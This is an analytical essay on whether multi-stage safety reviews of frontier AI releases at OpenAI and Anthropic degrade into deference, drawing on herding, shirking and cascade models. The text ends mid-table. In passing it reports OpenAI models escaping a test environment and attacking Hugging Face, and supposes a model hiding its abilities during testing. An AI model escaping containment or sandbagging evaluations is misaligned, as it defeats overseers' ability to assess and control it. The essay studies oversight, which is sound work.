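# Do staged safety reviews of frontier AI models collapse into deference to earlier approvals?

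## How a frontier model is reviewed before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Before companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release a new one to the public, several groups examine its safety in turn. This release review determines whether the company will release the model, and with what safeguards and limits on access. It deals mainly with the worst outcomes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the rules for the company's reviews, applies to "severe harm", defined there as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other safety work.

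A stage is a step of the review at which a person or group decides whether to approve the model, hold it, or ask for more evidence. That decision is the stage's verdict. A stage has a veto if it can stop the release alone. The evidence behind a verdict includes test results, expert opinions, and written arguments about what the model could do and what would prevent it. A chief executive who reads an advisory group's recommendation to release the model learns its verdict, but could in principle reach a different one after also reading the test results.

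Evidence seldom settles a release review on its own. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Where reviewers must use judgement, second and third opinions can help a lot, provided that each reviewer forms their own. If later reviewers approve because earlier ones did, the extra stages add no information. How easily that can happen depends partly on what reviewers at each stage see, when they see it, and what they can do about it.

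METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that the policies commonly provide for both internal and external oversight, though their approaches vary. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the order in which their reviewers act, and the two orders differ a good deal.

### OpenAI: from automated tests to the board

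OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, for instance by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

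The review begins with automated tests, which OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They then compile the results, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report. OpenAI's framework covers a new deployment only if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards document does not already address, so some models rely on work that OpenAI did for an earlier model.

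The Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive might consist of red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, or of laboratory studies by outside evaluators. The test scores alone do not determine the group's finding, because the group also considers how sound the tests were.

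If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. In this report, staff identify the ways severe harm could occur, match each to specific safeguards, give evidence of how well those safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, request further tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones. OpenAI asks the group to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

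The advisory group studies the evidence more closely than any other stage of the review, but it can only advise. The final decision belongs to what the framework calls OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership decides whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk, and it can do so without the group. OpenAI says explicitly that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for renewable one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one.

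The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership. Under the framework, the committee can observe the process, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework does not specify whether the committee reviews every model, or whether it does so before release.

Later events have partly filled that gap. In October 2025 OpenAI finished restructuring into a public benefit corporation alongside a nonprofit, on terms negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, reports that the committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require the company to halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally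 requested a delay. He added that many other times its requests for more data before a final review had in practice delayed a model, and that the company had not pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee, as the last stage of review, sometimes acts before release and sometimes objects. As far as Not For Private Gain could establish, Kolter did not publicly explain which models the committee delayed or why.

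The same group doubts that the committee can check much for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the board of the corporation that the committee oversees. The committee can read the file and ask questions, but it depends heavily on what others put in the file.

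In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It hardly changes the chain. It refers to the older framework for the details of who decides on deployment, and OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document adds one body, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

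### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gives some idea of how the chain of reviews works under pressure. Astra was the first model that the company placed at the Critical threshold. OpenAI disclosed on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

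On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the threshold because, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It also concluded that the safeguards were now sufficient for release, and OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, described a further gate that the company had added before staff may use the model internally. This is a "blocking" evaluation of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to stay within its instructions and authorised limits.

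The evidence in these announcements is fairly detailed. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak attempts, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It is harder to tell who made each decision, because OpenAI wrote "we" in all three announcements and never attributed a decision to the advisory group, the chief executive or the board committee. An outsider can see that OpenAI held the model back for some weeks and then approved it, but not whether reviewers at different stages disagreed.

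The framework also has no list of adequate safeguards for Critical capability, only an instruction to halt further development until OpenAI has specified a standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two recent warnings, the early evidence about Astra and an incident in which other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That day Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. But in September Not For Private Gain found the April 2025 version still in force, and complained that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards at the moment they were needed. The complaint has some force, because whoever judged those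 safeguards sufficient had no published Critical standard to apply. A reviewer without a standard has more reason than usual to rely on what colleagues have already concluded.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In the same weeks, a dispute broke out over who produces the evidence at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models and designed ways to contain them. The Next Web relayed the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) and on 18 August added a company spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. As of that update,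 the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The two accounts differ on whether this arrangement still amounts to a Preparedness team.

The Next Web argued that a named team used to decide whether a model had reached a critical threshold, and that no single team now has a full view of the risks. The first claim is doubtful, because the framework gives that decision to the Safety Advisory Group. But the reorganisation can change the material that reaches the group. If specialists report separately, the group may be the first to look at all the risks together, and fewer people may have had a chance to catch an error in one specialist's work. The outlet also set out a case for the change, which is that people who work next to the engineers know the model better, and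 that a central team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on.

### Anthropic: a review that follows the calendar

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic's earlier policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required, and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them in time. A rewrite in February 2026 shifted the emphasis from these fixed requirements to written argument. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It centres on the Risk Report, in which the company explains how dangerous it believes its models are and why it is going ahead with them. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model.

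Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write the draft. They present the evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, describe the protections, estimate the remaining risk, and say whether the benefits justify it. Reviewers at every later stage therefore read a document that already contains a verdict. Colleagues then criticise the draft, with instructions to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and points that need more evidence. The drafters may revise the report in response. Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments at this point.

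The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any development or deployment plans that depend on it can proceed. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

Once they have approved the report, they promptly send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, along with their decision and the internal feedback. Including the feedback is a strength of the procedure because it lets directors see what colleagues objected to. Ordinarily, though, the policy requires only that the board and the Trust be notified of a decision, and gives them no vote on it. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the case for going ahead, meaning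 that Anthropic argues its own models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already create.

When a report gets an external review, Anthropic sends it to the reviewers within one week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to publish comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report by the time the reviewers receive it. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require that order.

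Anthropic must hold an external review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted", or if the Trust requests one. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust finds that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The Trust gained the power to request a review in April 2026, along with the power to approve the choice of reviewers. When neither condition applies, external review is an aspiration, which Anthropic describes as an experiment.

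The written conditions for those reviewers are strict. They may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone there, and they should not depend entirely on business from Anthropic and similar companies. They read a nearly complete version of the report and may publish anything about it except confidential details. But the report is Anthropic's own account of the evidence, though the company expects to spend some time answering their questions.

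Because Risk Reports are published on a schedule, many releases fall between two of them. A report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. A model that Anthropic releases just after that date could wait about seven months for a report that covers it, because the current report would appear a month later and the next one six months after that. To narrow the gap, Anthropic publishes a shorter analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose main risks it has already analysed in public. But the policy does not require the board, the Trust or an external reviewer to look at these shorter analyses. The only stage the policy names for an individual release is the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval of the deployment decision.

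Anthropic has begun to add checks at other points. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes a review process before internal deployment and includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of the risk assessment. Claude belongs to the family of models under assessment, so its opinion can hardly count as an outside one.

### Outside testers and governments

An organisation that tests a model directly, rather than reading reports about it, gets evidence that did not come through the company. OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators only if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence it is reviewing. In the newer legal document, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input.

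Governments take part in some reviews. When OpenAI disclosed its early findings about Astra on 7 August, it promised to work with "relevant government agencies" and selected AI safety organisations to test the model's capabilities. It did not name the agencies or say that they could delay or stop the release, which followed 27 days later. OpenAI's preliminary verdict was already public when the agencies began their work.

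In the table below, "both" means that reviewers at that stage see evidence and at least one earlier verdict. Every stage that can stop a release is marked "both", and the people who review a model before there is any verdict can only advise.

| Stage | What it sees | What it can do | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: testing staff | Evidence, from their own tests | Advise, through the Capabilities Report | Before release |
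| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Evidence, in the two reports and any expert opinions | Advise; ask for more tests | Before release |
| OpenAI: chief executive or delegate | Both | Approve or stop, with or without the group's advice | Before release |
| OpenAI: board and its Safety and Security Committee | Both | Delay, stop or reverse | Before release in some known cases; can also review later |
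| Anthropic: experts who draft the Risk Report | Evidence | Advise | After release for public models; sometimes before it for models in internal use |
| Anthropic: internal critics | Both, since the draft contains conclusions | Advise | Same as the drafters |
| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Both | Approve or stop | The officer approves deployments before release; both approve each Risk Report |
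| Anthropic: board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Both | Receive notice; approve or refuse if marginal risk is central; the Trust can require external review | After the two officers approve the Risk Report, so usually after release |
| Anthropic: external reviewers | Both | Advise, in public comments | Within about five weeks of the board and Trust receiving the report, so usually after release |
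| Government agencies, in the case of Astra | Both: their own tests and OpenAI's published preliminary finding | Advise; OpenAI described no power to stop | OpenAI announced the tests before release but gave no dates |

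## Why a later reviewer may agree with an earlier one

At OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewers at every stage that can stop a release can see at least one earlier verdict. When they approve a model that colleagues have already approved, they may have assessed it themselves or only deferred to the earlier approval, and outsiders can't tell which.

### Independent judgement

Two reviewers judge independently if, given the truth about the model, one reviewer's errors carry no information about the other's. Suppose that Ana and Ben review a model that is in fact too dangerous to release, and that Ben misses dangers of this kind 30% of the time. If he is independent of Ana, his chance of missing this one is still 30% when Ana has missed it. In symbols:

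P(Ben errs | truth, Ana errs) = P(Ben errs | truth)

Two good reviewers will usually agree because both are right, so their agreement doesn't prove that one deferred to the other. Independence is therefore defined "given the truth", and concerns only whether the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty, if the members are equally competent, independent, and right more than half the time. Release reviews seldom take a majority vote, but independence matters just as much where each stage has a veto. A dangerous model then gets through only if every stage misses the danger, and if the stages' errors are independent, the chance of that is the product of their miss rates.

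Aircraft engineers make the same calculation. If a part has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that it and its backup both fail should be one in 100 million. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) shows how badly this calculation can go wrong, using the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. A number too large for the software shut down the guidance computer, which passed control to an identical backup. The backup received the same number and shut down milliseconds later.

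Reviewers can make the same mistake without speaking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that people's judgments are statistically independent because they do not influence one another. They may have read the same witness reports, learned the same methods, or worked in the same hot and noisy room, and any of these can bias their judgments in the same direction.

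In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) revised Condorcet's result for jurors who share evidence. They proved that as such a jury grows, the reliability of its majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and goes no higher. If we know that a defendant is guilty and ten jurors vote to acquit, the evidence is probably misleading, so the eleventh juror will probably vote to acquit too. Similarly, if a company's test results are misleading for one model in ten, the majority of a thousand skilled reviewers reading those results will still misjudge about one model in ten.

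No one on that jury deferred to another juror. Deference means giving the same verdict as an earlier stage because that stage gave it. To identify it, we have to ask what the reviewer would have decided without knowing the earlier verdict. Deference also depends on the reviewer's signal, which is what they learn from their own examination of the evidence about whether the model is safe enough to release. A reviewer might defer to an approval when that signal is weak but still hold the model back when it strongly suggests the model is unsafe, so the stage still adds some information.

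Collapse is the extreme case, in which a later stage would approve the model regardless of its own signal, so its approval adds no information. One route to collapse is an information cascade, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines as a situation where a person's best choice no longer depends on their private signal.

### Counting reviewers whose errors overlap

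Most real reviewers fall somewhere between independence and perfect duplication. A formula from the statistics of sampling converts a group of them into the number of independent reviewers who would supply the same amount of information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between pairs of reviewers' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If each reviewer's error has variance v, the average of n independent errors has variance v/n. Correlation raises this to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number of reviewers is v divided by this higher variance.

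Five reviewers whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, or 2 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for estimates with correlated errors.

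Recent work on AI judges gives some idea of how much shared errors can reduce the value of extra reviewers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven developers to classify the logical relation between pairs of short texts, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could raise that to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges of the same ability. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel.

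*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss in a panel of ten open-weight models, which together provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. Using models from different families, or different styles of prompt, did not remove the shared errors. These results concern language models doing short, repetitive tasks, and the errors of people reviewing a release could be more or less correlated. To estimate that correlation, a company would need a fair number of approvals that it later learned were mistakes.

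Correlated errors also make vetoes less effective. Two independent reviewers who each miss 30% of dangers will both miss 9% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they will both miss 19.5%. A company that assumed independence and multiplied the miss rates would underestimate this risk by more than half.

### Six explanations for one approval

Suppose a company is preparing to release a model called Larch. Its testers conclude that Larch gives no meaningful help with biological weapons and approve it. A safety panel then approves it too. The panel could have done so for any of at least six reasons, and an investigator with enough access could tell them apart.

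The panel may have separate evidence that supports the same conclusion. The testers put written questions to Larch, while the panel commissioned a laboratory study in which novices with Larch did no better than novices with a search engine. A company hopes to get this kind of separate evidence from a second stage. If the testers later discover that their questions were faulty, the panel's study still supports approval.

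The panel may instead have studied the testers' results carefully and come to the same conclusion from the same evidence. If Larch recognised that it was being tested and hid its abilities, both groups are wrong for the same reason. Hiding the testers' verdict from the panel would make no difference, but correcting the test would change both verdicts.

In a less comfortable case, panel members read the file and have doubts, but they have spent an afternoon on Larch and the testers have spent six weeks, so they infer that the testers must have seen something reassuring. The earlier verdict has changed what they believe, and even in confidence they would say that Larch is probably safe. They would become less sure if they learned that the testers had spent only a day on it. Relying on a colleague's opinion in this way can be sensible, but it becomes a problem when several stages in a row do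 it, each assuming that someone earlier looked closely.

A panel member who herds to protect their reputation still thinks Larch is dangerous, but does not want to contradict respected colleagues with what may be a false alarm. Their signed verdict would differ from the one they would give in an anonymous ballot.

Panel members may also agree because they only skimmed the file, since the testers have a reputation for being thorough. An anonymous ballot would not reveal this, because these members did not read closely enough to form doubts. An investigator could test for it by planting a known flaw in the file. If reliance on earlier checks reduces effort, members who believe others have already checked the file will miss the flaw more often than members who believe they are the only reviewers.

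Lastly, suppose the chief executive had approved Larch before the panel met. A member might object openly and then sign anyway, because they believe they have no right to refuse. This is obedience to authority. It depends on rank, so the same approval from a junior tester with the same evidence would not have moved them. Unlike in reputational herding, the member does not mind colleagues knowing about the objection.

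There is less evidence about obedience in serial checks than about the other causes. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites interviews with healthcare workers about double-checking doses of medicine, in which a tendency to defer to authority was one of the reported risks. In a release review, rank usually rises from one stage to the next, so obedience may affect the early stages most. For example, an advisory group whose members the chief executive appoints may try to guess what the chief executive wants. That would also produce matching approvals, but with earlier reviewers deferring to later ones.

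Several of these causes can act on the same person at once, but they are worth separating because a measure that works against one may be useless against another. For example, an anonymous ballot can help a reviewer who is afraid to dissent, but it won't fix a faulty test.

### Agreeing to protect a reputation

The standard account of reputational herding comes from economics. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued that managers sometimes copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. They showed that this can be rational for managers who care about their standing in the labour market, even though it is wasteful for society. They also applied the idea to decisions within firms.

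The model needs little change to fit a release review. Ana gives her verdict on an AI model, and Ben gives his after seeing hers. Each reviewer is either able or poor at the job, and neither knows which. An able reviewer is more likely to get a favourable signal when the AI model is safe than when it is dangerous. A poor reviewer's signal is noise. Ana and Ben care only about what observers, such as senior colleagues and future employers, think of them. The observers see both verdicts, learn later whether the AI model was safe, and revise their opinions of the two reviewers accordingly.

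Scharfstein and Stein then assumed that able people's signals tend to match, even when they are wrong. This is reasonable because able reviewers attend to the real features of a model, so a surprise that misleads one of them will often mislead another. Poor reviewers make random, unrelated mistakes. Matching verdicts therefore suggest that both reviewers are able, while conflicting verdicts suggest that at least one is not.

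Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that half of reviewers are able and half of models are safe. Able reviewers read a model correctly three times in four and always get the same signal as each other, while poor reviewers in effect toss a coin. Ana approves the model. Ben's own signal is unfavourable, and after weighing it against her approval he thinks the model equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If observers take his verdict as an honest report of his signal, they will put the chance that he is able at these values:

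| Ben's verdict | If the model proves safe | If it proves dangerous | What Ben can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, with Ana | 64% | 50% | 57% |
| Hold, against Ana | 17% | 50% | 33% |

If Ben is right and Ana is wrong, observers' confidence in Ben stays at 50%, where it started, because his correct answer counts in his favour but his disagreement with Ana counts against him. If both are wrong, he loses nothing because they share the blame. The worst outcome for him by far is to hold a safe model that Ana had approved.

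So Ben approves. Observers who understand his position realise that he would have approved whichever signal he received, and they learn nothing from his verdict. Their estimate stays at 50%, which is still better for him than the 33% he could expect from dissenting. The review has collapsed into deference, even though Ben has examined the evidence and has a real doubt to report.

Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding requires able people's signals to be correlated. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this is true only in a special case, which in a symmetric version of the model means that the starting odds are exactly even. If an AI model is more likely than not to be safe before anyone reviews it, Ana's approval makes that even more likely. An able reviewer would then probably get a favourable signal, so Ben has a reason to pretend he got one even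 if his signal and Ana's are independent, though correlation makes that reason stronger. In a long enough line of such reviewers, herding is certain to begin at some point.

The correction makes the theory more relevant to AI companies. A company is unlikely to prepare a model for release unless it expects the model to pass, so favourable starting odds are probably normal.

Reviewers with good reason to believe in their own ability are less inclined to herd. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that in some conditions less promising people contradict their predecessors too often in order to look able, which they call "antiherding". In the theory, observers eventually learn the truth. After a release review they may not, because a company that holds a model back does not see what it would have done, and a dangerous flaw in a released model may stay hidden for years. But if observers never learn the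 truth in the example above, they put Ben's ability at 60% when he agrees with Ana and 33% when he does not, so he has a slightly stronger incentive to agree than if they did learn it.

### When every checker relies on the others

Reduced effort affects a review earlier than reputation does, because a reviewer who barely looks has no evidence of their own to suppress. Extra reviewers help a great deal if each makes the same effort as they would alone. If one reviewer catches 70% of faults and misses 30%, three independent reviewers of that quality would all miss the same fault only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if each relaxes because the other two are there, and catches only 30%, all three would miss a fault 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), which is worse than the 30% missed by one careful reviewer.

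Three independent reviewers together catch more faults than the single careful reviewer as long as each catches more than about 33% of them, which is less than half the original rate. If they slack off but stay above 33%, the company gets less than it paid for but is still safer than with one careful reviewer.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, modelled a team whose members each watch a system for errors. If an error gets past everyone, the system crashes and every member suffers the same penalty. Vigilance takes effort, so each member chooses a miss rate by weighing that effort against the risk of a crash. In a larger team, somebody else is more likely to catch the error, so each member's effort prevents fewer crashes and each makes less effort. Cheng proved that the individual miss rate always rises with the size of the team.

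Adding members makes a crash less likely only if the marginal cost of vigilance drops steeply as people relax. Formally, the elasticity of that marginal cost with respect to the miss rate must exceed 1. Members then slacken only a little before further slackening stops being worthwhile, and the added member more than offsets the lost vigilance.

In the borderline case, every halving of a person's miss rate takes the same additional effort. The elasticity is then exactly 1, and adding people to the team makes everyone's job easier without changing the chance of a crash. If one person working alone would miss 10% of errors, two people would each miss about 32% and three would each miss about 46%, so the team would still miss 10% in both cases.

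Cheng's members work side by side and do not see each other's findings. A later reviewer of a release knows more about what others found, and experiments suggest that this matters. Cymek had participants search images for rare targets, a task similar to reading mammograms. About 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other. When the second inspector could not see what the first had marked, Cymek found no sign of slacking. In another experiment with the same design, second inspectors could see the marks, and they spent significantly less time searching than their partners had. Even so, the pairs found more targets than people working alone.

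Time spent is an imperfect measure of attention. In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had people inspect circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had marked the boards. The robot marked every defect correctly until the last round, when it missed five. People checking after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, against 4.2 for people working alone. Yet both groups uncovered nearly the whole surface of the boards and rated their own effort as high. A company could have the same problem in a release review, where a log might show that every reviewer opened every document but not how hard they were thinking.

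By this measure, the robot's partners caught 66% of the missed defects instead of 84%. That is a serious loss, but far smaller than the drop in effort that would make three reviewers worse than one.

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the best-known warning about extra checks, that this could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* describes the three mechanisms in Sagan's argument. The first is common-mode error, in which one fault brings down every component, as when a fire in one engine destroys an aircraft however many engines it has. Similarly, adding guards raises the chance that one of them is working for the enemy. The second is social shirking, in which people leave a job to others who could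 do it. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel well protected take greater risks.

Some of Sagan's mechanisms apply to a release review better than others. An extra reviewer cannot make the model itself fail, so the closest equivalent of a common-mode error is a flaw in the evidence that all the reviewers use. Overcompensation is easier to imagine, for example if developers attempt a riskier release because they trust later stages to catch any problem. Shirking applies most directly. Ghaffarzadegan connects it with the finding that bystanders often decide nothing is wrong because nobody else looks worried. A reviewer who has a vague doubt, but sees that earlier reviewers approved the model without concern, is in much the same position.

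In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a guard force, common-mode error made additional guards counterproductive. Shirking wasted effort and made common-mode error worse. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, a response to Sagan, Bunn accepted that such effects occur but pointed out that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit, so the number needs careful thought. The laboratory results support Bunn's reading, at least for teams of two.

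### The argument for collapse

With these mechanisms in hand, it is possible to set out the argument that staged reviews collapse into deference:

1. Later reviewers learn the earlier verdicts before they form their own.
2. Those verdicts reach them with less than the full evidence.
3. They give the earlier verdicts more weight than their own signals.
4. Their incentives do not push them back towards their own signals.
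5. Therefore the extra stages add no information.

Chief executives and boards learn earlier verdicts before reaching their own, but not every reviewer does. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works from test results and expert opinions, and reaches its finding before any formal verdict on the release. Agencies or outside evaluators who run their own tests can also form a view from fresh evidence, even if they have heard the company's view. A defender of the deference argument can answer that a Capabilities Report reveals much of what its writers think through its choice of tests and its tone. That is a fair point, but such hints influence a reviewer less than a formal approval does.

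Companies do send later reviewers supporting material along with the verdicts. Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, receive the Risk Report and the internal criticism of it. This is a serious objection to explaining agreement as a cascade, because the theory depends on people seeing what others chose but not why. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that if everyone could see all the earlier signals, the group's knowledge would keep growing and later members would almost certainly choose correctly. But a part-time director with a few days to read a long technical report may take in little beyond its conclusion. Even reviewers who read everything can be misled by the same faulty test.

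Reviewers are more likely to put earlier verdicts above their own signals when those signals are weak. Someone who has watched a model design a working attack on a well-protected system will not be reassured by four earlier approvals. Ottaviani and Sørensen discuss a version of their model in which some signals settle the question beyond doubt. In that version, if signals are independent, a later agent who receives a decisive contrary signal acts on it no matter how many earlier agents chose otherwise. Collapse into deference is therefore most likely in borderline cases, where every reviewer has only a vague impression and a company most needs several opinions.

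Incentives can also discourage deference. External reviewers may build a reputation by finding what insiders missed, and directors may fear blame for a disaster more than the annoyance of a delay. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formally asked for a delay twice, according to its chair, so reviewers in at least one late stage have been willing to interrupt progress toward release. Such dissent may still be uncommon because, in Scharfstein and Stein's model, the individual dissenter bears the penalty, which is heaviest when the dissenter turns out to be wrong.

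Even if all four premises are true to some degree, the conclusion is too strong. Partial deference reduces the information a stage adds, but the stage adds none only if its reviewer would approve whatever they found. The premises would have to hold for every signal a reviewer might plausibly receive, including alarming ones. A later stage can also improve a review without adding a judgement of its own. Cymek describes an earlier experiment on chemical quality control in which second checkers slackened, but the people whose ratings went to them did not. Testers who expect a board committee to question their report have a reason to test more thoroughly, which benefits the company even if the committee approves every model.

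## Information cascades in a chain of approvals

Reviewers can defer to earlier approvals even if they work hard, speak honestly and have no reputation to protect. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explain why. In both papers' models, people decide one after another. Each person may have a private signal, which could be wrong, and sees what earlier people chose but not the signals behind their choices. Rational people soon start copying those before them, and they often copy a mistake.

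Banerjee gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred diners know that, before any tips, A has a 51% chance of being better. Each also has a private tip, and all the tips are of equal quality. Ninety-nine favour B, but the diner whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner infers that the first one's tip favoured A. That tip cancels her own, so she relies on the 51% and goes to A as well. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she did. All 100 diners end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

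None of these diners makes an error. The second one does the best she can for herself, but if she had followed her own tip, everyone behind her would have learned what it was. Banerjee calls the harm to them from losing that information the "herd externality". People who don't yet know their places in the queue may all agree to prevent the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

In the simplest version of the 1992 model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people either adopt something or reject it. The starting odds are even, every signal is correct with probability p, and anyone who is undecided tosses a coin. Once adopters outnumber rejecters by two, or the other way round, everyone afterwards copies the majority. This happens quickly. Even if signals are barely better than guesses, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is less than 0.1%. In a long queue, the chance that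 people settle on the right choice is:

P(right) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

With signals that are 80% accurate, this comes to about 86%. Someone acting alone would be right 80% of the time, so watching any number of other people adds only about six percentage points.

### Five reviewers and one model

Suppose five reviewers examine Larch, the imaginary model, in this order: Ana, Ben, Carla, Dina and the board. Before anyone looks, the odds are 4:1 (a probability of 80%) that Larch is safe enough to release. Each reviewer then gets a good or bad signal that is right 80% of the time, and the reviewers' errors are independent.

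These signals are easy to combine using odds. Under Bayes' rule, a reviewer takes the odds that Larch is safe and multiplies them by the chance of getting the signal if Larch is safe, divided by the chance of getting it if Larch is unsafe. A good signal has an 80% chance of appearing if Larch is safe and a 20% chance if it is unsafe, so it multiplies the odds by four. A bad signal divides them by four.

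The reviewers also need a threshold for approval. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model does nine times as much harm as holding back a safe one. The expected harms of releasing and holding are equal when the odds that the model is safe are 9:1, so a reviewer should approve only when the odds are higher. For now, assume that each reviewer decides as if their decision were final.

| Stage | Odds before looking | After a good signal | After a bad signal |
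|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Ana | 4:1 | 16:1, approve | 1:1, hold |
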